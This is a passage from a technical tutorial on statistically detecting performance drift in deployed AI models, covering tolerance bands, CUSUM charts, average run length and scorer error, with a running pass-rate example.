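# Detecting when a deployed model drifts beyond acceptable limits: sequential change-point tests with a tolerance band

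## What a drift monitor watches and what its false-alarm rate means

Drift monitoring means repeatedly measuring a machine-learning model after its release and using a statistical rule to raise an alarm when its behaviour has moved away from an agreed reference. The rule comes from sequential change-point detection, a branch of statistics for data that arrive one at a time and whose distribution may change at an unknown moment. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how the field developed in industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. A factory inspector measured a feature such as the diameter of parts as they came off the line to decide whether the machine still worked properly. Someone who runs an AI assistant makes much the same decision using its pass rate.

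Tests before release can't fully establish how a model will behave once deployed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled environments, and that a model can respond differently to identical input. Participants in their workshops also complained that practitioners lack trusted guidelines for monitoring and its tools.

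### The set-up and a running example

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the problem for deployed language models. A scorer, which can be a rule, a classifier, a human or another model, turns each interaction or batch of interactions into a number, such as a pass rate or a refusal rate. These numbers, in time order, form the score stream. The baseline is the reference level of the score, which the team either fixes in advance or estimates from an initial stable period. The scores may shift at some unknown time because users ask for different things, the documents that the model retrieves have changed, or the provider has altered the model without notice. After every score, the monitor computes a statistic from the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time that statistic exceeds a threshold. Statisticians call the alarm time a stopping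 time because the decision to stop can use only scores already in hand.

AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is a public drift monitor that tracks Anthropic's model of that name on coding, reasoning and tool use, with a separate detector for the daily results of each. A detector becomes active only after ten days of results on the current tests. On 13 November 2026, the three detectors had 50 to 52 days of history, and none had found a sustained decline. How much this should reassure a user depends on how long a real decline would go undetected, which depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate.

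Suppose an assistant answers 200 test prompts a day, and a scorer marks each answer as pass or fail. In the stable period 90% pass, so the baseline is 90%. If the prompts pass or fail independently, the daily pass rate has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, which we round to 2. An unchanged assistant will then score 87% or lower about one day in fifteen, so one such day is weak evidence of drift. The true mean matters more than any one day's score. It is the pass rate the assistant would show over an endless supply of such prompts.

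The assistant's owner tolerates a drop of 2 points in that mean. The tolerance band, the range of acceptable true means, therefore has a half-width Δ of 2 points, and its lower edge (the band edge) is at 88%. A relevant change is any change that takes the true mean outside the band. The monitor must catch a drop of 4 points, to 86%.

### Why a 5% test every day does not stay at 5%

A simple rule is to run a one-sided test on each day's score. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm when the score falls below 86.7%, which is 1.645 standard deviations under the baseline. An unchanged assistant has a 5% chance of scoring that low on any one day. If the daily scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, over 14 days, rising to 79% over 30 days and 99% over 90.

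glide-py's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, the documentation of a software library, describes the same trap for a team that computes a fresh confidence interval for its chatbot's hallucination rate every week, and calls the habit peeking. Large monitoring systems multiply the problem, because they watch many features at once. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper on such systems, names the usual result, alarm fatigue: there are so many alerts that people stop reacting to them.

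With a fixed threshold, false alarms still build up when the data are pooled. Suppose the owner tests the average of all scores since launch, and again raises an alarm at 1.645 standard errors. False alarms build up more slowly because successive averages overlap heavily. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far sums of random noise wander, the standardised average eventually passes any fixed threshold. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, therefore rejected using "one-shot" tests, built for a data set of fixed size, on data that keep arriving. They noted that such a test, rerun after every new observation, will signal a nonexistent break with probability one.

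A cruder repair, the Bonferroni correction, limits the total error by dividing the 5% among the tests. For a year of daily tests, this leaves 0.05/365, or about 0.014%, for each day, and the alarm limit falls to 82.7%. Askin, Kutta and Dette (2025), who audit evolving algorithms for leaks of personal data in *Monitoring Violations of Differential Privacy over Time*, identify two weaknesses in this correction. The test becomes less sensitive the longer the monitoring is to last, and each day's test ignores the earlier days' results. In the running example, after a true drop to 86%, a day's score falls below 82.7% only about one day in twenty, so the drop goes unnoticed for some 20 days on average.

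Practitioners also combine a test with a minimum size of change. The hourly check in AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* records an incident only if the score has fallen by 12 points and a test against the previous week gives p < 0.01. A 1% test every hour would raise a false alarm about once in four days if the hours were independent (they are not, since the windows overlap). The 12-point requirement is presumably the main reason incidents are rare. No textbook formula gives the error rate of the combination, so publishing measured false-alarm rates, as the site does, is sensible.

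### Two guarantees

There are two standard ways to state the false-alarm rate of a monitor that tests repeatedly. Statistical process control, the tradition of factory control charts, uses the average run length (ARL), where the run length is the number of monitoring times until the first alarm. With no relevant change, the ARL is the mean time to a false alarm, and it is required to be at least some chosen value γ, say 365 days. Sequential testing instead bounds the lifetime false-alarm probability, the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period, by some α, say 5%. If T is the time of the first alarm with no relevant change, the first guarantee is E(T) ≥ γ and the second, for a period without end, is P(T < ∞) ≤ α.

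Either guarantee has to be weighed against the detection delay, the time from a relevant change to the alarm. Papers such as *CHASM* (2026) write the mean time to a false alarm as ARL₀ and the mean delay as ARL₁. The table shows three alarm limits for the running example, each applied to one day's score at a time. The scores are assumed to be independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points throughout. A false alarm is one that comes while the mean is still at 90%.

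| Alarm below | False-alarm chance per day | Mean time to false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Mean delay after a drop to 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7% | 5% | 20 days | nearly 100% | 1.6 days |
| 84.4% | 0.27% | 365 days | 63% | 4.6 days |
| 82.7% | 0.014% | 7,300 days | 5% | 20 days |

A monitor with a mean of 365 days between false alarms (its average run length, or ARL) has a 63% chance of a false alarm within a year and a 50% chance by day 253. Reducing the yearly chance to 5% requires a mean of 20 years between false alarms.

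The ARL determines the other figures for rules that judge each day separately, but not in general. For example, ten monitors that all raise a false alarm on day 365 have the same average as nine that raise one on day 10 and one that raises it on day 3,560. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) makes this objection to the ARL and controls the error probability instead.

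On the usual charts with a constant threshold, the probability of a false alarm before a real change comes arbitrarily close to one if the change is late enough. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) therefore uses the ARL, the mean time to a false alarm, but its claim that the same happens with any non-trivial rule is too strong. In *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020) let the threshold rise with time and keep this probability under α however late the change comes. They call the ARL condition the "weaker requirement".

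The choice between the two measures depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer spends an hour on the logs and restarts the monitor, one false alarm a year does little harm, and the ARL is a good measure of the burden. If the alarm suspends the service or opens a dispute with the provider, the owner will care about the chance of ever having a false alarm. Yu and colleagues also analyse an intermediate option, a rule that bounds the chance of a false alarm within any window of a chosen length.

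### Where the guarantees come from and what they cost in delay

The limits in the table come from Shewhart charts, the oldest kind of control chart, which use only the latest observation. *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page* (Aue and Kirch, 2024) explains that E. S. Page's 1954 cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart brought in the whole history of the process. The CUSUM keeps a running sum of deviations from a reference value, resets it to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold, so a modest shortfall repeated over several days adds up.

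Combining evidence across days shortens the delay considerably. In 1971 Lorden showed that among all rules with an ARL of at least γ, the smallest achievable worst-case delay grows like log γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the score distributions before and after the change differ. Yu and colleagues trace how later work proved the CUSUM optimal in this sense. For normal scores the divergence is the squared drop over twice the variance, so a 4-point drop with a standard deviation of 2 gives 16/8 = 2. With γ = 365 the formula gives a delay of about 3 days, against 4.6 for the single-day limit. With γ = 7,300 it gives about 4.5 days, against 20. These are approximations for large γ and assume that the owner knows both distributions exactly, but they suggest that much of the extra delay under the strict limit in the table comes from judging each day alone.

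Chu and colleagues started the other tradition in econometrics, where the analyst doesn't know the in-control distribution in advance. They assumed a training period free of change, estimated the model from it, and monitored new data against that estimate. Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing (2015), in *On the use of estimating functions in monitoring time series*, describe the general method. The analyst sums the deviations of the new scores from the training estimate and compares the sum with a boundary that widens over time. The boundary is set so that an unchanged stream has probability α of ever crossing it. Monitoring may run without end (open-end) or stop after a fixed number of observations (closed-end). The level α is exact only as the training period grows to infinity, so with 50 days of baseline scores a stated 5% is an approximation.

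The shape of the boundary determines which changes the monitor detects quickly. Kirch and Tadjuidje Kamgaing note that any two boundaries with the same α cross at least once, so a boundary that detects an early change faster than another will be slower for some later changes. *TWIN* (2025) lists three aims for such tests: holding the level, having power against small changes, and detecting larger changes quickly. It finds that the literature has given far more attention to the first aim than to the other two.

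Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) remark in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* that the two traditions developed rather independently, and they know of only one theoretical comparison, by Yu and colleagues. It covers independent scores whose means before and after the change are both unknown. With an ARL of γ, the delay is at most of order (σ²/κ²) log γ, where σ is the noise level, κ is the size of the drop, and γ is at least n, the number of scores before the drop. With a lifetime false-alarm probability of α, the delay is at most of order (σ²/κ²) log(n/α). For daily scores and a change after a year, taking γ = n = 365 and α = 0.05, the two logarithms are 5.9 and 8.9. If the constants in the two bounds were equal, which the theory does not establish, the delay would be about 50% longer under the lifetime guarantee. That increase is modest, and the bound under the lifetime guarantee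 grows slowly with n. For a change after ten years, its logarithm is 11.2.

A less obvious drawback of the lifetime guarantee is that the monitor may never detect a change. The statistic that Yu and colleagues use compares the average score before a candidate change with the average after it. Once many scores have come in after the change, the precision of that comparison depends on the n scores before it, so further data hardly help, while the threshold keeps rising. A change that follows a short history, and that the monitor misses at first, therefore becomes harder to detect over time. A constant threshold avoids this problem but eventually raises a false alarm.

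The tolerance band lengthens the detection delay under both guarantees. If 88% is acceptable and the monitor must detect a drop to 86%, the two means are only 2 points apart, compared with 4 points in the table. Because the delay bounds scale with 1/κ², halving the gap κ makes them four times as long.

### Independence, autocorrelation and long-run variance

All these figures assume that the daily scores are independent, so today's score does not help predict tomorrow's. That would hold if the owner tested the assistant on 200 fresh, randomly drawn prompts each day and its surroundings never changed. Xie doubts that deployed language models behave this way, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts.

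Autocorrelation is the correlation between a score and earlier scores in the same stream. If the document index that the assistant searches repeatedly goes stale for a few days and then recovers, bad days will come in runs. If scores average 1 point below the mean on the day after a score 2 points below it, the autocorrelation at a lag of one day is 0.5.

The long-run variance is the variance of a score plus all its covariances with earlier and later scores. It determines how much sums and averages over many days fluctuate. For independent scores it equals the ordinary variance, which in the running example is 2² = 4. If the autocorrelation is instead 0.5 at a lag of one day and halves with each further day, the covariances with later scores add up to 4, those with earlier scores add up to another 4, and the long-run variance is 12. A 30-day average then has a standard error of about 0.6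 points, compared with less than 0.4 for independent scores. A one-point dip in that average is therefore 1.6 standard errors instead of 2.7.

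## Choosing the score and setting the tolerance band

The assistant's owner tolerates a 2-point drop in the true mean. A stricter owner might tolerate none and test the null hypothesis that the mean is still exactly 90%. Most change-point tests have a null hypothesis of no change, but this is almost never true for a deployed model because its surroundings always change a little. With enough data, a test will detect the effect, however small. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model whose accuracy slips from 95% to 94.99%. A monitor could eventually detect this drop, but keeping the model would usually be better than paying to retrain it.

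Scoring more prompts each day makes the problem worse, because the test detects small drops sooner. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.1 points, a single test at the 5% level needs nearly seven years of scores at 200 prompts a day, but only 25 days at 20,000 prompts a day.

### Real losses that may not matter

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a compressed or sped-up model is exactly as accurate as the original. Both models answer the same benchmark questions, and the test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one. A surplus of questions that only the altered model gets wrong is therefore evidence of degradation.

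Kübler and colleagues stored the short-term record of the text (the key-value cache) at lower precision in Llama-3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, and the test pooled across all tasks gave p = 0.025. The evidence for this drop is moderate. They flag a model if any of three tests gives p < 0.05, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 15%, and one of the three missed that threshold here (p = 0.076). For the smaller Llama-3.1 8B, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, and the pooled p-value was below 0.0001.

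A real loss of 0.3 points may be worth accepting for a faster model, and Kübler and colleagues agree that such a model can be useful. But they object to fixed accuracy thresholds, such as an earlier rule that treated differences of up to 2 points as negligible, because these ignore sampling error. Their objection is sound for limits on the observed difference. A tolerance band instead limits the true mean, and the test must still allow for sampling error before it signals that the mean has left the band.

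Their other objection, that no threshold suits every data set, is harder to answer. They ran the 8B model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 questions, and 5,604 of these came out the same way every time. Dropping such questions nearly halves the number to run and loses little information about degradation, but it also nearly doubles any drop measured in percentage points. Δ therefore applies only to the set of prompts it was chosen for. If the assistant's owner removes 100 of the 200 prompts because their results never change, the equivalent tolerance rises from 2 points to 4.

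### From acceptance control charts to relevant changes

Industrial statisticians faced the same problem decades earlier. Many processes shift slightly with the season or the operator, and if a chart signals every shift, people make adjustments that only add variation. *Optimized control charts using indifference regions* traces the remedy to R. A. Freund's acceptance control chart of 1957. The ISO standard *Acceptance control charts* (1993) gives the chart an acceptable zone around the target, a rejectable zone far from it, and an indifference zone in between. In the indifference zone, quality is too poor to ignore but not poor enough to clearly justify an adjustment. For the assistant, this zone runs from 88%, the band edge, down to 86%.

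The owner has to choose both levels, and a narrower indifference zone between them requires more data. Suppose the owner runs one test on an average of daily scores and accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error. Distinguishing 88% from 86% then takes 11 days of scores, while distinguishing 88% from 87% takes 44 days.

Dette and Wied (2014), in *Detecting relevant changes in time series models*, brought the same idea into change-point testing. Their null hypothesis is that the distance ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ between a parameter's values before and after a change is at most Δ, and the alternative is that it exceeds Δ. Setting Δ = 0 recovers the classical hypothesis, along with the problem of trivial changes that Joseph Berkson described in 1938. Their test examines a completed series in which both values are unknown. Heinrichs adapted the hypothesis to a machine-learning model that is monitored over time.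 The null hypothesis is then |μ(t) − μ₀| ≤ Δ at every time t, where μ(t) is the true mean score and μ₀ is the baseline.

### Where to put the band

Heinrichs allows μ₀ to be a fixed target, such as 95% accuracy, or a value from the model's history, such as its average over the first month. A fixed target suits an owner who has promised users or a regulator a certain level. It also keeps small declines from adding up unnoticed. If the owner instead resets a baseline after every update, two drops of 1.5 points leave the assistant 3 points worse without its score ever leaving the band. A historical baseline makes more sense when the score itself means little, for instance because it depends mainly on how hard the test prompts are.

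The owner of a pass rate mainly fears a fall, which a one-sided test detects sooner because at the 5% level it requires a shortfall of only 1.645 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a two-sided test. Kübler and colleagues chose one-sided tests for this reason. Heinrichs prefers a two-sided band because an improvement without a plausible cause also deserves investigation (the scorer may have become more lenient, for example). The case for a two-sided band is stronger for a refusal rate, since an assistant that refuses too little may help with dangerous requests, while too many refusals make it useless. The band can be wider on one side than the other.

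The band can also apply to more than the mean. In Dette and Wied's formulation, θ may be the variance or the entire distribution function. In the second case, Δ limits a distance between distributions. This adds nothing for pass/fail scores, because the pass rate determines the whole distribution, but it can matter a great deal for grades from 1 to 5. If an assistant used to earn a 3 for every answer and now earns a 1 for half of them and a 5 for the rest, its mean is unchanged. However, few owners could say how much harm a distance of 0.05 between two distributions would do, although one of the betting-based monitors described later needs a tolerance, ε, of this kind. If the worst answers are the main concern, it is simpler to put a band on the share of answers graded 1.

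A single overall band can hide a serious drop in quality for a small group of prompts. If a tenth of the prompts are in Portuguese and their pass rate falls by 15 points, the overall rate falls by only 1.5 points and stays inside the band. A separate band for Portuguese would catch this drop, but with 20 Portuguese prompts a day, the daily pass rate has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so smaller drops would be slow to detect. Adding bands also increases the number of false alarms, as does testing for more days.

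Kübler and colleagues deal with the false alarms by taking the largest standardised drop on any task and comparing it with simulated values of that maximum for an unchanged model. With 8-bit weights, the 8B model lost only 0.11 points overall and the pooled test gave p = 0.21, but the worst-task test gave p = 0.014. In their simulations, pooling has more power when all tasks deteriorate together. The severity of the errors may still decide whether to pool, regardless of power. An owner who accepts a 2-point rise in wrong opening hours will hardly accept the same rise in dangerous medical advice, so the two need separate bands.

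### How wide the band should be

The most direct way to justify Δ is to compare the cost of intervening with the cost of the harm. Dette and Wied mention a bank that refits its risk model after every small change and spends more on transaction costs than it gains from more accurate forecasts. Suppose the assistant answers 5,000 questions a day, each failed answer costs $1, and a replacement model costs $9,000 and lasts 90 days. A 2-point drop causes 100 extra failures a day, which cost $9,000 over the 90 days, so replacing the model saves money only if the drop is larger. The cost per failure is the weak point in this calculation, because an average is a poor guide if a few failures do most of the damage.

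Where a contract or certificate already sets a limit, the owner can calculate the band edge from it. ISO derives the acceptable process level from the limit for individual items, by requiring the mean to be far enough inside that limit that only a chosen share of items falls outside. In this case each daily score is an item. If a contract requires a pass rate of at least 84% on all but one day in 40, and the daily scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the mean must be at least 84 + 1.96 × 2 = 87.9%, so the band edge is about 88%. The multiplier is 1.96 because normally distributed scores fall more than 1.96 standard deviations below their mean about one day in 40. Scores that are far from normal would need a different multiplier.

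Harmless variation gives a lower limit for Δ. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model a second time, with different serving software, on one graphics processor instead of eight, and on an older type of processor. None of this should affect accuracy in theory, but between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers switched between right and wrong. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.2 points, and accuracy on single tasks moved by up to 0.53 points. They also cite earlier work that found deviations of up to 9% for reasoning models, which would far exceed a 2-point band. But some of this spread is the sampling noise of a finite test, which the monitor's threshold already covers, so an owner who sets Δ to the largest observed deviation counts that noise twice.

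Medicine has a more formal procedure. In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a margin fixed in advance. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, starts from M1, the established drug's entire benefit over a placebo. The usual margin, M2, is smaller because the new drug should preserve a share of that benefit, and the size of the share is a clinical judgment. By analogy, if the assistant passes 90% of the prompts and replaced a system that passed 80%, its advantage is 10 points. An owner who insists on keeping four fifths of that can accept a loss of 2 points, so Δ = 2.

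The choice of four fifths is open to dispute. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, made this complaint about the FDA's 2010 draft, calling the decision "subjective" and probably often not well understood. Still, under this procedure the owner sets the margin before seeing the data and gives a reason for it. Some tests for relevant change also use the data to estimate the largest deviation, which may help owners who can't settle on a single value.

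Drift monitoring reverses the burden of proof used in these trials. The trial's null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, so noisy data make approval harder. In drift monitoring, the null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, so noisy data make an alarm less likely, and the absence of an alarm does not prove that the mean is inside the band. An owner who needs that proof, for example before accepting a provider's update, can swap the two hypotheses, as Dette and Wied point out.

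### Scorer errors shrink the change

An insensitive measurement makes two treatments look more alike than they are, a danger that the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a consultation draft, treats as critical. An imperfect scorer has the same effect on drift. Let the sensitivity be the probability that the scorer passes a truly good answer, and the specificity the probability that it fails a truly bad one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected measured pass rate:

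measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the same before and after a change, so it cancels, and the measured change is the true change times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, this factor is 0.7. A true drop from 90% to 86% then appears as a drop from 83% to 80.2%, which is 2.8 points instead of 4. The band's half-width must likewise shrink from 2 points to 1.4. If the owner leaves it at 2, the band will allow a true drop of nearly 2.9 points.

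Detection is still slower after the band is adjusted. The gap between the band edge and the drop that the monitor must catch has shrunk from 2 points to 1.4, and at a measured rate of 83%, the daily standard deviation has risen from 2.1 points to 2.7. Detection delay grows roughly with the variance divided by the squared gap, so it is about three times as long. The owner can instead correct each score with the 1978 Rogan-Gladen formula, which subtracts (1 − specificity) and divides the result by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This keeps the gap at 2 points, but the division enlarges the noise as much as the change, so detection is no faster.

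The factor of 0.7 comes from answers that people have also labelled. If they label 100 good and 100 bad answers, its standard error is about 0.05, which makes the 1.4-point half-width uncertain by only 0.1 points. With an imperfect scorer, a fixed limit on the true pass rate needs far more labels than a band around a measured baseline, because the last term in the equation no longer cancels. By the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, the same 200 labels leave a standard error of about 4 points in the corrected pass rate, however many prompts the scorer marks. Reducing this to 1 point would take about 1,500 labelled good answers.

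Some scorers miss too many defects to measure drift reliably. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that language models judging agents that handle customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that human reviewers had identified. If a scorer detects a fifth of bad answers, the measured drop is at most 0.2 times the true drop, so a true drop of 4 points appears as at most 0.8 points. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no formula could recover those defects from a score of zero.

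All these corrections assume that the scorer's error rates stay the same when the assistant changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this judge invariance, and it can fail even if nobody changes the scorer. For example, the assistant's old failures might be mostly empty replies, which any scorer can detect, while its new ones are confident false statements. The scorer's specificity then falls just as the assistant gets worse, and the measured pass rate may hardly move. The owner therefore needs people to keep labeling a sample of recent answers.

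## How a CUSUM chart works and how to fit it to the tolerance band

Once the assistant's owner has chosen a score and a tolerance band, they need a rule that turns daily scores into alarms. Page's CUSUM chart is the natural first choice because it combines evidence from many days and requires storing only one number. But the textbook version has no tolerance band, and a one-point drop will usually trigger an alarm within weeks. The owner can fix this by changing one of the chart's two settings.

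### From the likelihood ratio to a running sum

Suppose for now that there is no band, and that the mean either stays at μ₀ or falls to μ₁ on some unknown day. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly one score x favours the lower mean. It is the logarithm of the probability density of x under μ₁ divided by its density under μ₀. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives a simple form, which for a drop is

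log-likelihood ratio = ((μ₀ − μ₁)/σ²) × (μ₀ − x − (μ₀ − μ₁)/2)

The first factor is the same every day, so only the second matters. The second factor is the day's shortfall below the baseline, minus half the drop. With a baseline mean of 90% and a mean of 88% after the drop, it is positive for any score below 89%.

If the owner knew when the drop began, they could add up these terms from that day on. Since they don't, they take the largest sum over all possible starting days. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show why this needs no stored history. Each new score adds the same term to every sum already under way, so the largest sum stays the largest. If it turns negative, the best starting day is tomorrow, and the sum is zero. Writing k for half the drop gives Page's recursion:

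S today = max(0, S yesterday + shortfall − k)

Here k is the reference value, and the alarm comes when S exceeds the threshold h.

Page reached the same result by starting from the sequential probability ratio test. This test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches either an upper limit, where the tester accepts that there has been a change, or a lower limit, where the tester rejects it. Page restarted the test after every rejection and suggested zero as the lower limit, which later proofs confirmed.

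The table applies the recursion to a week of invented scores, with k = 1 point (suited to a drop of 2 points) and h = 10 points. The true mean falls to 86% on day 5.

| Day | Score | Shortfall below 90% | Shortfall − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 89% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 92% | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 85% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 86% | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 85% | 5 | 4 | 11 (alarm) |

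All seven scores are above 84.4%, the single-day limit that gives one false alarm a year on average, but the last three together are enough to trigger a CUSUM alarm.

The sum also helps to date the change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, puts the start of the shift just after the last zero, which here is day 5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, estimates the new mean from the final sum divided by the number of days since that zero. Here this gives 90 − 1 − 11/3 = 85.3%. Such estimates tend to exaggerate the drop, because the chart stops when the scores have been running low.

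### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged a monitor by its worst-case delay, which is the mean delay when the change comes on the least favourable day, after the least favourable scores. For a CUSUM, the worst case is a drop that begins when the sum is at zero. Lorden proved that simple rules, including Page's, achieve the smallest possible worst-case delay in the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved without this limit that, at any threshold, no rule with an ARL at least as long as the CUSUM's has a shorter worst-case delay.

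Both theorems assume independent scores, a sudden and lasting change, and exact knowledge of the distributions before and after it. The owner can estimate the distribution before the change (with errors that affect the false-alarm rate) but can't know in advance how far the pass rate will fall. Wang and Xie suggest using the smallest change the owner wants to detect. They warn that the CUSUM is no longer optimal when the real distributions differ from the assumed ones, and that the loss in performance depends on the size of the mismatch.

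*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives a formula for calculating this loss. When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly log(ARL) divided by an information rate. For normally distributed scores, that rate is 2k(s − k), where s is the actual drop and both k and s are in standard deviations. It is largest at k = s/2, which is why textbooks set k to half the drop. The chart in the table has k = 0.5, which suits a drop of 1 standard deviation. If the pass rate actually falls by 2 standard deviations (4 points), the information rate is 1.5 instead of the maximum 2, so the delay is only about a third longer than with perfect tuning. If the chart is tuned for twice the real drop, k equals s and the information rate is zero. S then no longer tends to rise after the drop, and only noise can carry it over the threshold. When false alarms must be rare, it is therefore safer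 to underestimate the drop than to overestimate it.

Misjudging the shape of the distribution can also delay the alarm. Itkin applied the CUSUM within single answers to detect when a language model starts to hallucinate, using 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). A CUSUM that treated these measurements as independent and normally distributed took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, compared with 11 to 13 for a neural network that learned its own score and a theoretical minimum of about 1.3. Even the network caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations at the chosen false-alarm rate. A daily pass rate is much easier to model because an average over 200 independent answers is close to normal.

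### Calculating the average run length

The statistician David Siegmund found an approximation to the ARL that fits on one line. It replaces the daily steps of S with a continuous random path that can't go below zero. Let δ be the average daily movement of S, in standard deviations of the score, and let u(x) be the expected time to an alarm when S stands at x. Then ½u″ + δu′ = −1. The boundary conditions are u′(0) = 0 at the floor and u(b) = 0 at the threshold b. Solving for a start at zero gives

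ARL ≈ (exp(−2δb) + 2δb − 1) / (2δ²)

and, when δ = 0, ARL ≈ b². Real scores arrive in jumps, so S overshoots the threshold a little, and the reset at zero has a similar effect. Siegmund corrected for both by setting b = h + 1.166, with h in standard deviations. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) adopts the formula for its simplicity and notes that Woodall and Adams recommended it in 1993.

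The chart in the table has k = 0.5 and h = 5 in these units, so b = 6.166. While the mean stays at 90%, S drifts down by half a standard deviation a day, and the formula gives (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 days between false alarms. After a 4-point drop, δ is 1.5 and the mean delay is 3.9 days. The single-day limit of 84.4% took 4.6 days to catch that drop, with a false alarm every 365 days.

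These approximations are close to the exact values. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* numerically computes the run lengths for a two-sided chart with the same settings. It gives an ARL of 465 days with no change, which corresponds to about 931 for a one-sided chart, and a delay of 4.0 days for a 4-point drop. Bourazas considers the formula quite accurate for k up to about 1. Above that, it overstates the ARL. At k = 1.5, the formula gives an ARL of about 1,230 for the threshold that his table lists for 1,000.

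Lorden's limit is a rougher guide at this scale. For a 2-point drop and an ARL of 938 days, log(ARL) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 13.7 days, while the chart takes only 10. This is consistent with the theorem, which ignores a constant that matters little when false alarms are extremely rare. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) gives a version of the bound that includes the constant.

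The 
effect of the threshold h depends on the sign of δ. The ARL grows exponentially with h when S tends to fall, but the delay grows only in proportion to h when S tends to rise. Raising h from 10 points to 14 lengthens the ARL from 938 days to about 7,000, while the delay after a 2-point drop goes from 10 days to 14.

### From run length to a yearly false-alarm chance

An owner can use the ARL to calculate the risk of a false alarm this year. After the first few days, an unchanged assistant is about equally likely to set off the chart on any day, so the run length is approximately exponential, and the chance of a false alarm within n days is 1 − exp(−n/ARL). With an ARL of 938, the chance within 365 days is 32%.

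The daily chance of a first alarm is slightly lower at the start, because S begins at zero and needs time to climb, so the exponential formula slightly overstates the yearly figure. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) presents a different monitor, designed to keep this chance the same at every step. In simulations with a pass rate of 50%, its run lengths had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 493. The two are nearly equal, as is typical when the chance per step is constant.

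The owner can also choose an acceptable false-alarm probability first and work back to the threshold. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in 365 days, the ARL must be 365/0.0513, or about 7,100 days, which requires a threshold of about 14 points. These calculations don't hold if the scores are autocorrelated.

### A reference value is not a tolerance

A chart with k = 1 point eventually raises an alarm after a 1-point or 2-point drop, even though it subtracts k from every shortfall and the owner has declared both drops acceptable. If the mean falls from 90% to 89%, the average shortfall is exactly 1 point, so S no longer tends to rise or fall, but noise carries it over the threshold after b² = 38 days on average. After a 2-point drop, the alarm comes in about 10 days.

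Setting k equal to the tolerated drop of 2 points still gives early alarms at the band edge, although it is the textbook choice for catching a 4-point drop. With a threshold of 5.2 points, this chart has the same ARL of 938 days at 90%, and it catches a fall to 86% in just over 3 days. At the band edge, however, S again has no tendency to fall, and an alarm comes after only 14 days. The ARL of 938 days applies only to an assistant that hasn't changed at all, so the owner can't use it to predict how soon an alarm will follow an acceptable change.

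Monitoring tools for medical AI use the ordinary CUSUM chart. AIM-CU's *Methods*, the documentation for a tool from FDA researchers, ties k to the size of the change to be detected and gives defaults of k = 0.5 and h = 4 standard deviations. The tool has no separate setting for a tolerated change. For the assistant, these defaults would raise an alarm about 8 days after an acceptable 2-point drop.

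The ordinary CUSUM chart detects change well. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) used one to track how often a breast-cancer detector returned a negative result. It caught a change of 1.5 standard deviations in 5 days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. This makes it a good choice for a hospital that wants to know about any change. If small changes are harmless, the hospital needs to know how often the chart gives false alarms for a model that has already changed slightly.

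### Calibrating at the band edge

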